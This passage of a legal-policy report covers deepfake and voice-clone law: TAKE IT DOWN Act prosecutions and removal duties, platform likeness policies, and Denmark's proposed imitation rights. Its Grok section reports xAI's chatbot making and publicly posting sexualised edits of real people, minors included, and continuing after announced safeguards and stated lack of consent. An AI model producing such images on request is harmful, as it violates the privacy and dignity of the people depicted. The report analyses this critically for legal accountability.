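The Act doesn't cover ordinary voice clones, because it applies only to intimate "visual" depictions. A pornographic video with a cloned voice is covered because of its images, but an audio clip isn't, however explicit. The Act would not have helped Manfred Lehmann, the Maryland principal or the voters who received the fake Biden call. Prosecutors still rely on older offences such as fraud in voice-clone cases. In November 2026, a Florida man was sentenced to 47 months in prison for a $260,000 cryptocurrency fraud in which he used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice, according to the Justice Department's *Port St.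 Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes Strahler's harassment of at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. He sent them real and AI-generated nude images of themselves, sent fake pornographic videos of one woman to her colleagues, and threatened to circulate more unless the women's mothers sent him nude photos. He had more than 24 AI platforms installed on his phone.

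Beck's *The Rabbit Hole*, a review of the first cases under the Act, recounts that Strahler posed as a sympathetic friend to one of the women while sending her messages from unknown numbers. Local police questioned him two days after she went to them, and they say he admitted it. Stopping him was harder than finding him, because the messages resumed after police arrested him and a court ordered him not to contact her.

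In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The forgery charge accounts for at most two of those years. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the Act took effect only in the last weeks of his harassment campaign.

His guilty plea also left open whether images with visible flaws count as digital forgeries. According to Beck, the first woman could tell that some images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched, and the body was not like hers. A defendant who went to trial could argue that such images are not "indistinguishable" from real ones, as the definition requires. Prosecutors would answer that the test is what a reasonable person would think, not what someone who knows her own body would think. That answer is less convincing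 for crude fakes, which can still humiliate the person shown.

Federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men in May 2026. They accuse a 51-year-old from New Jersey of posting AI-generated pornography of politicians, actresses and musicians to a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI says it identified him by comparing his profile picture on the site with driving licence records. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, with some images made from high school yearbook photos. Beck concludes that the Act has been useful against prolific offenders, but finds it unclear how well it will work against a classmate or former boyfriend who makes a few images. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that, according to experts, these prosecutions are becoming more difficult.

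The government can also act against a website before convicting anyone. In June 2026, US authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published sexual deepfakes of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* put the number of images and videos in the hundreds of thousands. To approve the seizure, a judge only had to find probable cause that the domains were being used to break the law. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges. Seizing a domain removes the site's address but not its files, so the arrest may matter more in the long run if the operator kept copies.

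### The 48-hour rule

A person can get an image removed without proving a crime, or even that the image caused harm. The request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. a physical or electronic signature, from the person shown or someone they have authorised;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide;
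4. contact details.

The platform then has to remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. The Act does not require proof of identity or a statement under penalty of perjury.

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post. It also applies to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business, whoever supplies the images. Email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, lists messaging apps among the services covered (FTC, 2026). An encrypted service probably could not search for copies in conversations it cannot read.

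Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies". This wording is weak because a cropped image is not identical, and the Act does not explicitly require platforms to block the same image if someone uploads it again.

Some platforms already go further than the Act requires through StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity. The person's own phone or computer turns the image into a code, and only the code goes to participating platforms. For photos, StopNCII uses Meta's PDQ method, which reduces an image to 256 ones and zeros that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. Resizing the image changes only a few of those digits, so a platform can treat two images as a match if their codes differ in, say, 31 places or fewer. This method can detect copies of an image the person already has, but like the NO FAKES Act's fingerprints, it can't detect a new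 fake.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The rule for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the criminal offences. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints that day. It had already written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Apple and Discord, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude image. The letters said the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests, and the FTC (2026) warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

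The nudify companies' obvious defence is that the removal duty applies to images "published on the covered platform", and a tool that sends an image to one customer may not have published anything. This argument would be weaker for a company with a public gallery of users' results. The FTC told the companies only that its staff had "reason to believe" the Act covered them, which is not a formal finding. Even if the FTC is right, a nudify company could comply by removing images on request and keep selling the tool.

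The letters may still help the FTC in court. To win civil penalties for breaking a rule of this kind, the FTC normally has to show that the company knew, or must have known in the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful. A company that has received a letter explaining the law will struggle to argue that it didn't know.

The FTC says it is investigating violations, but it does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act by early December 2026. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), guidance for people whose requests platforms have ignored for 48 hours. These people depend on the FTC because the Act does not let them sue the platform. It doesn't let them sue the uploader either, and the campaign group NCOSE wants Congress to fill that gap by passing the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue whoever distributes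 sexual deepfakes of them (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, 2026).

### YouTube and Spotify's own rules

For a voice clone or a fake advert with no nudity, American platforms mostly decide for themselves what to remove. YouTube has gone further than most by searching for copied faces. After trials with clients of the talent agency CAA and some of its most popular channels, it began opening its likeness detection tool to members of its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025. The programme had more than three million members. At launch, the tool worked like this:

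1. The creator opens the tool in their YouTube account and agrees to let YouTube process data about their face.
2. They scan a code with their phone, photograph a government identity document and record a short video of themselves.
3. YouTube compares that face with faces in videos that other people upload.
4. The creator sees a list of possible matches and decides which are fakes. YouTube warned that the list could include genuine footage of them.
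5. They can ask YouTube to remove a video under its privacy rules, make a copyright claim if it copies their footage, or simply file the match away.

YouTube therefore does not automatically remove a video when it finds a match. It considers whether the video is realistic, whether the uploader labelled it as synthetic, and whether it is parody or satire. It is more concerned about fakes that show a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. Under its ordinary privacy procedure, YouTube may give the uploader 48 hours to deal with the complaint before reviewing it. By then, YouTube would already have had to remove a sexual image covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

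The tool searched only for faces, so it would not have helped Lehmann, since the Berlin YouTuber copied just his voice. Someone who finds a clone of their voice can still ask YouTube to remove it under the privacy rules, which have covered AI-made voices and faces since 2024. That year, YouTube also said it was developing a way to detect cloned singing voices through Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material. Clones of ordinary speaking voices are harder to detect, because millions of people talk on YouTube and many of them sound alike.

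The number of eligible creators shows only how many people YouTube could protect. To show how many it has protected, YouTube would need to publish how many requests it receives, how many it grants and how long it takes. Even then, a low number of removals might mean that fakes are rare, that creators don't mind most of them, or that the tool misses the worst ones.

Spotify's rule, announced in September 2025, is simpler and stricter. It allows a track to imitate a singer's voice only if that singer has authorised it. Labelling the track as AI-generated does not exempt it. The wording is broad enough to cover human soundalikes. If Spotify applied the rule consistently, it would have to remove "Heart on My Sleeve" even if the song contained no copyrighted recording.

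A strict rule is easier for Spotify because almost everything on it is a finished song from a label or distributor, whereas YouTube also carries news, impressions and political satire. The distributor usually has the uploader's payment details, which could help an artist sue. But the rule depends heavily on artists noticing and reporting imitations. Spotify said in the same announcement that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year. Most spam does not imitate a known singer, so that figure is poor evidence of how well the rule on clones works.

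### Does removal work?

The best direct test of removal on request predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted to X 50 AI-generated nude images of women who do not exist. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity under X's own policy and the other 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

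The images were of the same kind, so the type of complaint is the most plausible explanation for the difference. A platform that ignores a copyright notice can lose its safe harbour and owe damages, whereas in 2024 a platform that ignored its own nudity policy faced no comparable risk. This is good evidence that legal pressure matters more than a platform's promises, although the experiment was small, covered one platform, and used images from accounts with no real audience. It also does not show that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has closed the gap between the two types of complaint. Copyright owners can sue, while the Act relies on an agency with limited staff. Repeating the experiment now would be an easy way to test whether the gap remains.

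Even prompt removal can come too late. If an image gets half of its remaining views every *h* hours, removing it after *t* hours prevents a fraction 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its total views. On a fast-moving social feed where *h* is 12, removal after the full 48 hours prevents only about 6% of the views. On a pornography site where people find old images by searching for a name, *h* might be 30 days, and the same removal would prevent about 95%. The 48-hour limit is therefore much more useful against images in permanent archives than against images that spread through a school in an afternoon.

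The formula is too pessimistic for images that people keep sharing, because each new post can start another wave of views. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this process in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023) and found that removal within 24 hours could still reduce the harm from the most viral posts, even on Twitter. But neither calculation includes saved copies, and removing an image doesn't undo the harm to the person shown when a colleague has already seen it.

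### The case for an appeal

The main objection to the Act is that it gives platforms more reason to remove images than to check the requests, which critics also say of the NO FAKES Act. Ignoring a valid request could cost a platform $53,088, while the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, so long as the circumstances made it look unlawful. The Act has no penalty for false requests, and it doesn't require platforms to tell uploaders about a removal or hear their side. Cole notes that free-speech advocates have warned of misuse and censorship. President Trump gave them some reason for concern when he told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

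Platforms do sometimes remove lawful material without checking. In a 2004 experiment for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Sjoera Nas posted a nineteenth-century text by Multatuli with ten internet providers. Its copyright had long expired, as the page stated. She then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented copyright society, and seven of the ten providers removed the text. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), a larger study of copyright notices, found that about 4% of requests targeted material that plainly did not match the work in question, and that more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. Automated systems sent most of those requests, so the rates may be quite different for people complaining about images of themselves.

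The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also harder to abuse than copyright law or the NO FAKES Act in one respect. It covers only intimate images, and a moderator can see at a glance that a clip of a politician giving a speech is not one. The risk of abuse is greatest for material that really is sexual or nude, such as the work of adult performers, because a stalker or rival could impersonate the performer and request its removal. News photographs and satire that contain nudity are at risk too, because the removal rule, unlike the criminal offence, has no exemption for matters of public concern. In 2025 the cartoon *South Park* showed a realistic AI-generated Donald Trump walking naked through a desert. A platform that received a complaint about a clip of that scene might well remove it to avoid trouble.

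Supporters reply that delay makes the harm irreversible. That is a strong reason to remove an image before hearing from the uploader, but a weak reason to deny an appeal afterwards, when the image is already offline and the person shown loses nothing while the platform looks at the evidence. On appeal, an adult performer could produce a signed contract, or a newspaper could explain why it published a photograph.

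Adding the NO FAKES Act's counter-notice to the TAKE IT DOWN Act would be a mistake, because a teenager might have to sue within two weeks to be sure of keeping a nude picture of herself offline. A better rule would keep the image down unless a human reviewer found good evidence of consent or public interest. Most abusers would probably not appeal if they had to give their real names. Congress could also penalise people who knowingly make false requests, as the NO FAKES Act would, without punishing someone who panics and reports the wrong link.

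## Grok's images of real people: when a platform's own AI makes and posts them

In early January 2026, more than four months before the 48-hour removal rule took effect, sexualised images of real people spread across X (formerly Twitter). X's own chatbot, Grok, had made and posted them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had bought X in March 2025, develops Grok.

### Eleven days of images

A user could tag @grok under someone's photo and type an instruction such as "Remove her clothes". Grok then edited the photo, and its account posted the result as a public reply. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the feature was first offered to paying subscribers, and X opened image generation to everyone in December 2025. In court filings, a South Carolina woman says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found Grok's altered version on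 X the next day. An Ohio claimant says Grok published at least six altered versions of a photo posted on New Year's Day.

The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period, used AI to identify the sexualised ones, and scaled up the result. LexisNexis also reports this figure. A more conservative review by The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

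Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites CCDH's figure for children as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's estimate doesn't quite support that wording. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be some 20% higher or lower from sampling error alone. CCDH also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, and such images are not always illegal. It did not examine the original photos or the instructions, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

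xAI changed the system twice in January. On the 8th, it restricted image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images, and meant that X had payment details for those who still could. On the 14th, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, called the measures a "welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

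The measures were incomplete. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on xAI's Grok platform.

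### Who made and who published each image

Musk's companies built and ran Grok, owned the account that posted its images, and operated the platform where they appeared. Users supplied only the instruction and, usually, someone else's photo. In Manfred Lehmann's case, by contrast, one company supplied the voice-cloning software, a YouTuber used it and posted the videos, and YouTube carried them.

X blamed the users who requested the images. Its safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This position has some merit, because Grok would not have made an undressed image of a particular woman if nobody had asked, and a person who asks for such an image knows what they want. In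 July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse images. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this was xAI's first such case against a user. At the time, xAI was defending lawsuits based on the opposite theory, that the company was responsible.

A user who types three or four words has done much less than someone who spends an evening with photo-editing software. xAI's model determined what the undressed body would look like, and xAI's computers produced the picture. The most sensible answer is that the user and xAI both made it. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the user made the image.

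It is harder to treat the user as the only publisher when Grok's account posts the image. The user caused the publication, but neither the user nor anyone at xAI saw the image first. This matters under laws that punish only knowing publication, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The user knew what they had asked for, whereas xAI could say that it knew nothing about a particular woman's photo. That defence weakens once she reports the image, as three of the San José claimants say they did. It also weakens for new images once a company knows that its account is posting thousands of similar ones, although general awareness may still fall short of actual knowledge.

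Many of the images might also fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A photo edited to put a clothed woman in a bikini is humiliating, but it may not show anything the Act defines as intimate.

In some cases nobody published anything on X. The fourth San José claimant, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. She learned of this in February, after his arrest on charges related to child sexual abuse material. X's reporting system could not have helped her, and neither could most voice and likeness laws, which don't cover private copies.

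### Section 230 and a model's own output

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. More than one party can therefore be responsible for the same image, and a service that is partly responsible for creating or developing it cannot use Section 230 as a defense for that image.

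xAI's best argument is that Grok is a neutral tool. The user chooses the victim, supplies or selects the photo and asks for the unlawful change, and the model carries out the request just as it would carry out a harmless one. The claimants can answer that the photo was lawful until Grok altered it. What made the image unlawful was the invented body, and that came from the model. Section 230's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect what generative AI produces, though judges have to interpret the words Congress passed and not what its members said decades later.

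No court appears to have ruled on this question for Grok's images. The closest decision, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns adverts. Investors say they lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram. They allege that at least 86 of these featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Wall Street analyst, and that the scammers used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate adverts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the March ruling by Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal district court in San Francisco.

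Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He relied partly on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advert about "making 10% weekly returns", and the tool added lines about escaping "living paycheck to paycheck". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a prompt from the scammers, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to Grok, because a request to remove someone's clothes contains none of the resulting picture.

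Meta also argued that it did not know what was in the adverts because software had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not plead ignorance because of that choice. He thought the adverts were so obviously fraudulent that a jury could infer actual knowledge from the review alone. A judge who agreed could reject a similar defence from xAI, at least for plainly abusive requests.

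*Bouck* has not settled the matter, though. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that Seeborg assumed the investors' allegations were true and made no findings of fact. The law firm Finnegan notes that in another case, *Suddeth*, the court granted Meta's motion to dismiss but let the claimants amend their complaint. The firm advises claimants to describe in detail the platform's part in creating the content.

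X has used Section 230 successfully when other people made the deepfakes. It was one of the companies that challenged California's AB 2655, a law on deceptive election content, and Judge John Mendez struck the law down in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* quotes his explanation that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". That is not true of an image that Grok made and posted.

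X might still argue that it is legally separate from xAI and that Grok's images therefore came from "another" provider. The San José complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), avoids this argument because it names only the AI companies as defendants. If a court accepted the argument in a different case, a corporate group could keep Section 230 protection for its platform by putting the chatbot in a subsidiary.

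Even without immunity, xAI would be liable only if claimants could show that it had broken a law. The right of publicity is an awkward fit because most of the images did not advertise anything.

### Investigations and lawsuits

| Who acted | Against | Started in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X | 12 January | No provisional finding announced |
| California's attorney general | xAI | January | No public outcome apparent |
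| Ashley St. Clair | xAI | 15 January | Dispute over which court should hear the case; no ruling on liability apparent |
| San José claimants | xAI | 23 January | Judge refused in September to pause or move the case |
| European Commission | X | 26 January | Undecided |
| UK Information Commissioner | X and xAI | 3 February | No public outcome apparent |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | xAI | By June | No reported ruling |

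Ofcom is investigating X because it has little power over xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the illegal-content duties in Britain's Online Safety Act cover AI images that users share with each other or find through search. They do not cover an image that someone generates in a private conversation with the separate Grok app, although pornographic output can trigger a duty to check users' ages. American claimants have more reason to pursue xAI, since Section 230 gives X the better defence. Asato's High Court claim could fill part of the gap in British law. According to *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026), it tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate.

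In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content and complaints about such content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

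The European Commission's case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that X may also have had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's features. This approach has an advantage over individual claims because the Commission does not have to decide who made or published any particular image, and X's own documents may be enough evidence. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

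The Commission also ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Belga's *European Commission investigates Grok over sexual AI images*. The case was still undecided on 3 December, and the order will expire within weeks unless the Commission extends it.

St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, has spent most of the year arguing about where she can sue. According to Newsday, she alleges that Grok's images of her include one made from a photo of her fully dressed at 14, and that xAI failed to remove the images after she complained. Within days of her suing in New York, a federal judge denied her an emergency order and asked why the case should not go to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to bring claims. xAI then defended its own Texas suit against her, in which it claims she broke those terms by suing in New York. She called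 the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*.

The New York judge refused in July to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). But on 28 September, the judge in the San José case declined to move it to Texas or pause it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had argued that the three claimants who use X accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. People who have never used X have not agreed to those terms, so they may have more choice of court than X users do.

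In March, three teenagers from Tennessee also sued xAI in California over sexual images made from their photos. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) identifies the case as a possible test of Section 230. xAI has itself sued to block a Minnesota law on nudification tools, and the judge questioned why it had waited three months if the matter was urgent, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

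### Days to change Grok, months to decide a case

Ofcom first contacted X on 5 January. X restricted the feature three days later and announced the broader ban on editing within ten days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines soon after. All three had restored access by early February, after receiving assurances about safeguards. Eleven months after Ofcom's first contact, neither Ofcom nor the Commission has decided whether X broke the law.

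Many governments and journalists were pressing xAI at once, so nobody can tell which of them changed its mind. The regulators' legal powers probably added to the pressure, since a letter from Ofcom matters more when a large fine could follow. Some of the delay is reasonable, because Ofcom has to gather evidence and let X respond to any provisional finding, and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal.

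Formal powers were also useful for checking X's promises. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom announced an audit of Grok in February, in which researchers would test it on X from accounts Ofcom controlled. Without such checks, the public would have had to rely on journalists to find out that the January measures were incomplete.

xAI could act quickly because Grok ran on its own servers and posted through one account, so a single change affected every user. If the same people had used an open-weight image model on their own computers, Ofcom would have had no company to contact that could switch it off.

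## Denmark's deepfake bill and the European Union's rules

EU law mostly leaves each member state to decide whether a particular clip of a person is illegal, so the European Commission's investigation of Grok will not settle that question for Denmark. Denmark's government wants to make it illegal to publish a realistic digital imitation of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent, even if the imitation is not sexual, defamatory or commercial.

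Nine parties, including the three then in government, agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025, and the Danish Ministry of Culture published the agreement. An early version, published in English by the European performers' group AEPO-ARTIS as *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), had a start date of 31 March 2026. The draft that Denmark sent to the Commission moved the start to 1 July, but both dates passed without the law taking effect.

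On 8 October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval that day, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), and parliament does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

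The ministry's notes to the version it sent to the Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), explain how the new rights would work. The October bill may differ in details, but it keeps the draft's general approach to satire, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

### Publishing without consent

Section 73a of the draft protects everyone, including foreigners, against realistic, digitally generated imitations of their appearance, voice or movements. An imitation of a voice alone is covered if people would recognise the voice. "Digitally generated" includes imitations made with simple editing software as well as AI, but the ban does not cover human impressionists.

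An imitation is realistic if people could mistake it for the real person. The ministry gives the example of a video that turns someone into a fantasy creature. Neon green skin and pink eyes would probably put the video outside the ban, but subtle fangs or elf ears might not.

The bill's ban applies only to making an imitation available to the public, so people could still make one and play it at a private party. Unlike Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the bill doesn't forbid supplying a cloning tool. Its closest provision extends courts' existing power to order the destruction of tools used mainly to make or use illegal copies. A singer might invoke this power against a voice model trained on her recordings, but the model's owner could reply that making an imitation is lawful.

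Whoever publishes the imitation is responsible, and the person imitated does not have to prove intent. Someone who reposts a fake believing it is genuine would therefore break the rule. They would have to take it down but might not owe damages, because Danish law generally awards damages only against people at fault.

Consent would have to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the publisher would have to prove it. A box ticked by a cloning company's customer would not be enough, because the consent has to come from the person copied, who could withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal would stop future publication but would not make earlier publication unlawful, and someone who had given consent in a contract would still face the consequences under contract law.

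Protection would last for 50 years after death. The ministry argues that a fake of someone who has recently died can hurt their relatives, and that fakes of the dead can distort the historical record. It rejected a permanent right because that would restrict expression too much.

### What performers would get

Section 65a of the draft adds a separate right for performers that covers imitations of their artistic performances. This right would cover a fake song in a singer's voice, while the general right would cover a fake television interview with the same singer.

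| | Everyone (section 73a) | Performers (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone, of any nationality | Nationals and residents of the European Economic Area |
| Court-ordered removal | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Ordinary Danish damages law | A reasonable fee and damages under the Copyright Act, if the publisher was at least negligent |
| Video and music sharing sites | Must deal with complaints about particular items | Also have copyright-style duties to keep material off the site |
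| Collective licensing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Fine or prison | No | No |

An American singer would apparently have to rely on the general right, as would most private people. For private people, the main benefit would be getting deepfakes removed. The draft does not give them a fixed sum like the NO FAKES Act's $5,000, so they would still have to persuade a court to put a value on the harm.

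Neither right creates a new crime. Denmark would still rely on its existing offences, including identity abuse, which covers improperly impersonating someone or manipulating their appearance and carries up to six months in prison. The victim usually has to bring an identity abuse case privately. Fraud and defamation law would also still apply.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes sharing sites liable for what users upload unless they try to obtain licences, remove infringing material promptly after a complaint and make their best efforts to stop it from reappearing. Denmark would apply the same rules to imitations of performances. The Commission objected that sites would in effect have to filter for realistic imitations, according to COMMUNIA's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026). Software that matches copies of known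 songs would miss new clones, and so would the NO FAKES Act's fingerprints.

According to COMMUNIA, which campaigns for a larger public domain, the Commission also considered the performers' term of protection incompatible with EU law. EU law normally counts 50 years from the performance, but the Danish right in imitations would last until 50 years after the performer's death. If an actor performed at 30 and died at 80, the ordinary right would expire around the time of the actor's death, and the Danish right would expire 50 years later.

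Denmark had to let the Commission comment because the draft regulates online services. Denmark must take the comments, dated 3 February 2026, into account as far as possible, but they do not stop parliament from passing the law.

### Satire that people might believe

The general ban would not apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. But even these imitations would need consent if they amounted to misinformation that could seriously endanger someone's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, privacy, reputation or property.

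The ministry's examples are a fake police chief who encourages vigilante justice and a fake celebrity who urges people to make large financial transactions. It would not matter whether the publisher realised that viewers might believe the clip. In a video, both the picture and the sound should make the joke clear, because many people watch social media on mute. Politicians and other public figures would have to tolerate more than private people.

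A question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, a record from parliament's culture committee, raises the Danish think tank Justitia's concern that the limit could create uncertainty for satirists, particularly because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". The ministry's notes define it as any untrue or misleading information that could cause harm, which describes a good deal of satire. How the limit applies to satire would therefore depend mostly on the word "seriously" and on how obvious the judge found the joke.

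Someone turned a photo from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau that such a clip might carry the word "satire" at the end, but that seeing her own face and body manipulated still crossed a line. She conceded that it would be difficult to separate real satire from satire used as an excuse, and said the courts would have to do it. Until there are some judgments, satirists will have little guidance on whether a clip is legal before they publish it.

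### Whether identity belongs in copyright law

The most persistent objection is that the bill uses copyright law. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue in *Copyright or personality rights?* that this puts a right based on human dignity into a system designed to reward creative work. Even copyright's related rights for performers and record producers, which do not require originality, protect a contribution such as a performance or a recording, and a person's own voice is not a contribution in this sense.

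They also argue that the two kinds of right have different limits. Copyright's exceptions allow quotation, teaching and parody so that the author's monopoly does not obstruct culture, and each exception must leave the author's normal sales intact. The limits on a right to one's image come from weighing privacy against free expression, and depend on factors such as public interest and the person's prominence.

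Their greatest practical concern is that a property-style right will encourage trade in people's identities. They cite the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who warned that deepfakes could become a "licensing opportunity". The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a similar worry about licences under the NO FAKES Act.

The Danish government replies that the new protection is closely related to the performers' right, and that the Copyright Act already regulates much of the material people use to make imitations. The government does not call section 73a a copyright, and it proposes to rename the statute the "Copyright etc. Act". It also excludes the general right from collective licensing because personal characteristics are so closely tied to personality. *Deepfakes*, a guest post on the legal blog The IPKat, likewise argues that placing the right in the Copyright Act does not make it a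 copyright.

The government's argument is stronger on section 73a. The section's satire exception requires the kind of balancing that Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro recommend, and the person copied can withdraw consent. The worry about trade is stronger for performers, whose right can be licensed collectively. But even under the general right, the ministry expects people to be able to make agreements transferring permission to use an imitation.

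The Commission objects that the draft borrows the phrase "making available to the public" from copyright, where EU courts have interpreted it in cases about songs, films and broadcasts. Judges would have to work out how those rulings apply to a person's face. The Commission invited Denmark to use a law other than copyright for the general right, and COMMUNIA recommends a general personality right instead.

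German law already gives people a right over their voice, and a Berlin court has enforced it against an AI imitation. The court awarded Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, a €4,000 licence fee without relying on any deepfake statute. The same right protected both his dignity and his commercial interests. The ruling makes it hard to argue that European courts are powerless without a new law.

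Danish personality rights are less developed. They rest partly on unwritten principles about the use of pictures. The ministry derives one of these, that commercial use of a person's image requires consent, from a 1965 Supreme Court ruling in a case about the actor Buster Larsen. The law is much less clear about voice clones that do not advertise anything. Section 73a would fill that gap and leave the older principles in place.

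Those older principles could still matter in a case like Lehmann's. The Berlin YouTuber's satire defence failed because the jokes were about the government, not Lehmann. In Denmark, the YouTuber could argue that the videos were mainly "criticism of power" and therefore exempt, whoever's voice they used. Lehmann could answer that the exception protects only imitations that are themselves satirical, and that each video ended with an advert. If Lehmann lost that argument, he might have to rely on the unwritten rule against commercial use.

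Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro prefer Spain's 1982 statute on honour, privacy and image, which they think can deal with deepfakes without major reform. It presumes harm once a claimant proves an unlawful intrusion, which would help people who cannot show a financial loss. Their case is weaker for voices, because the statute mentions a person's voice only in connection with advertising, commerce and similar uses, so someone who cloned a neighbour's voice as a prank could dispute whether it applied.

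### Reporting a clip under the Digital Services Act

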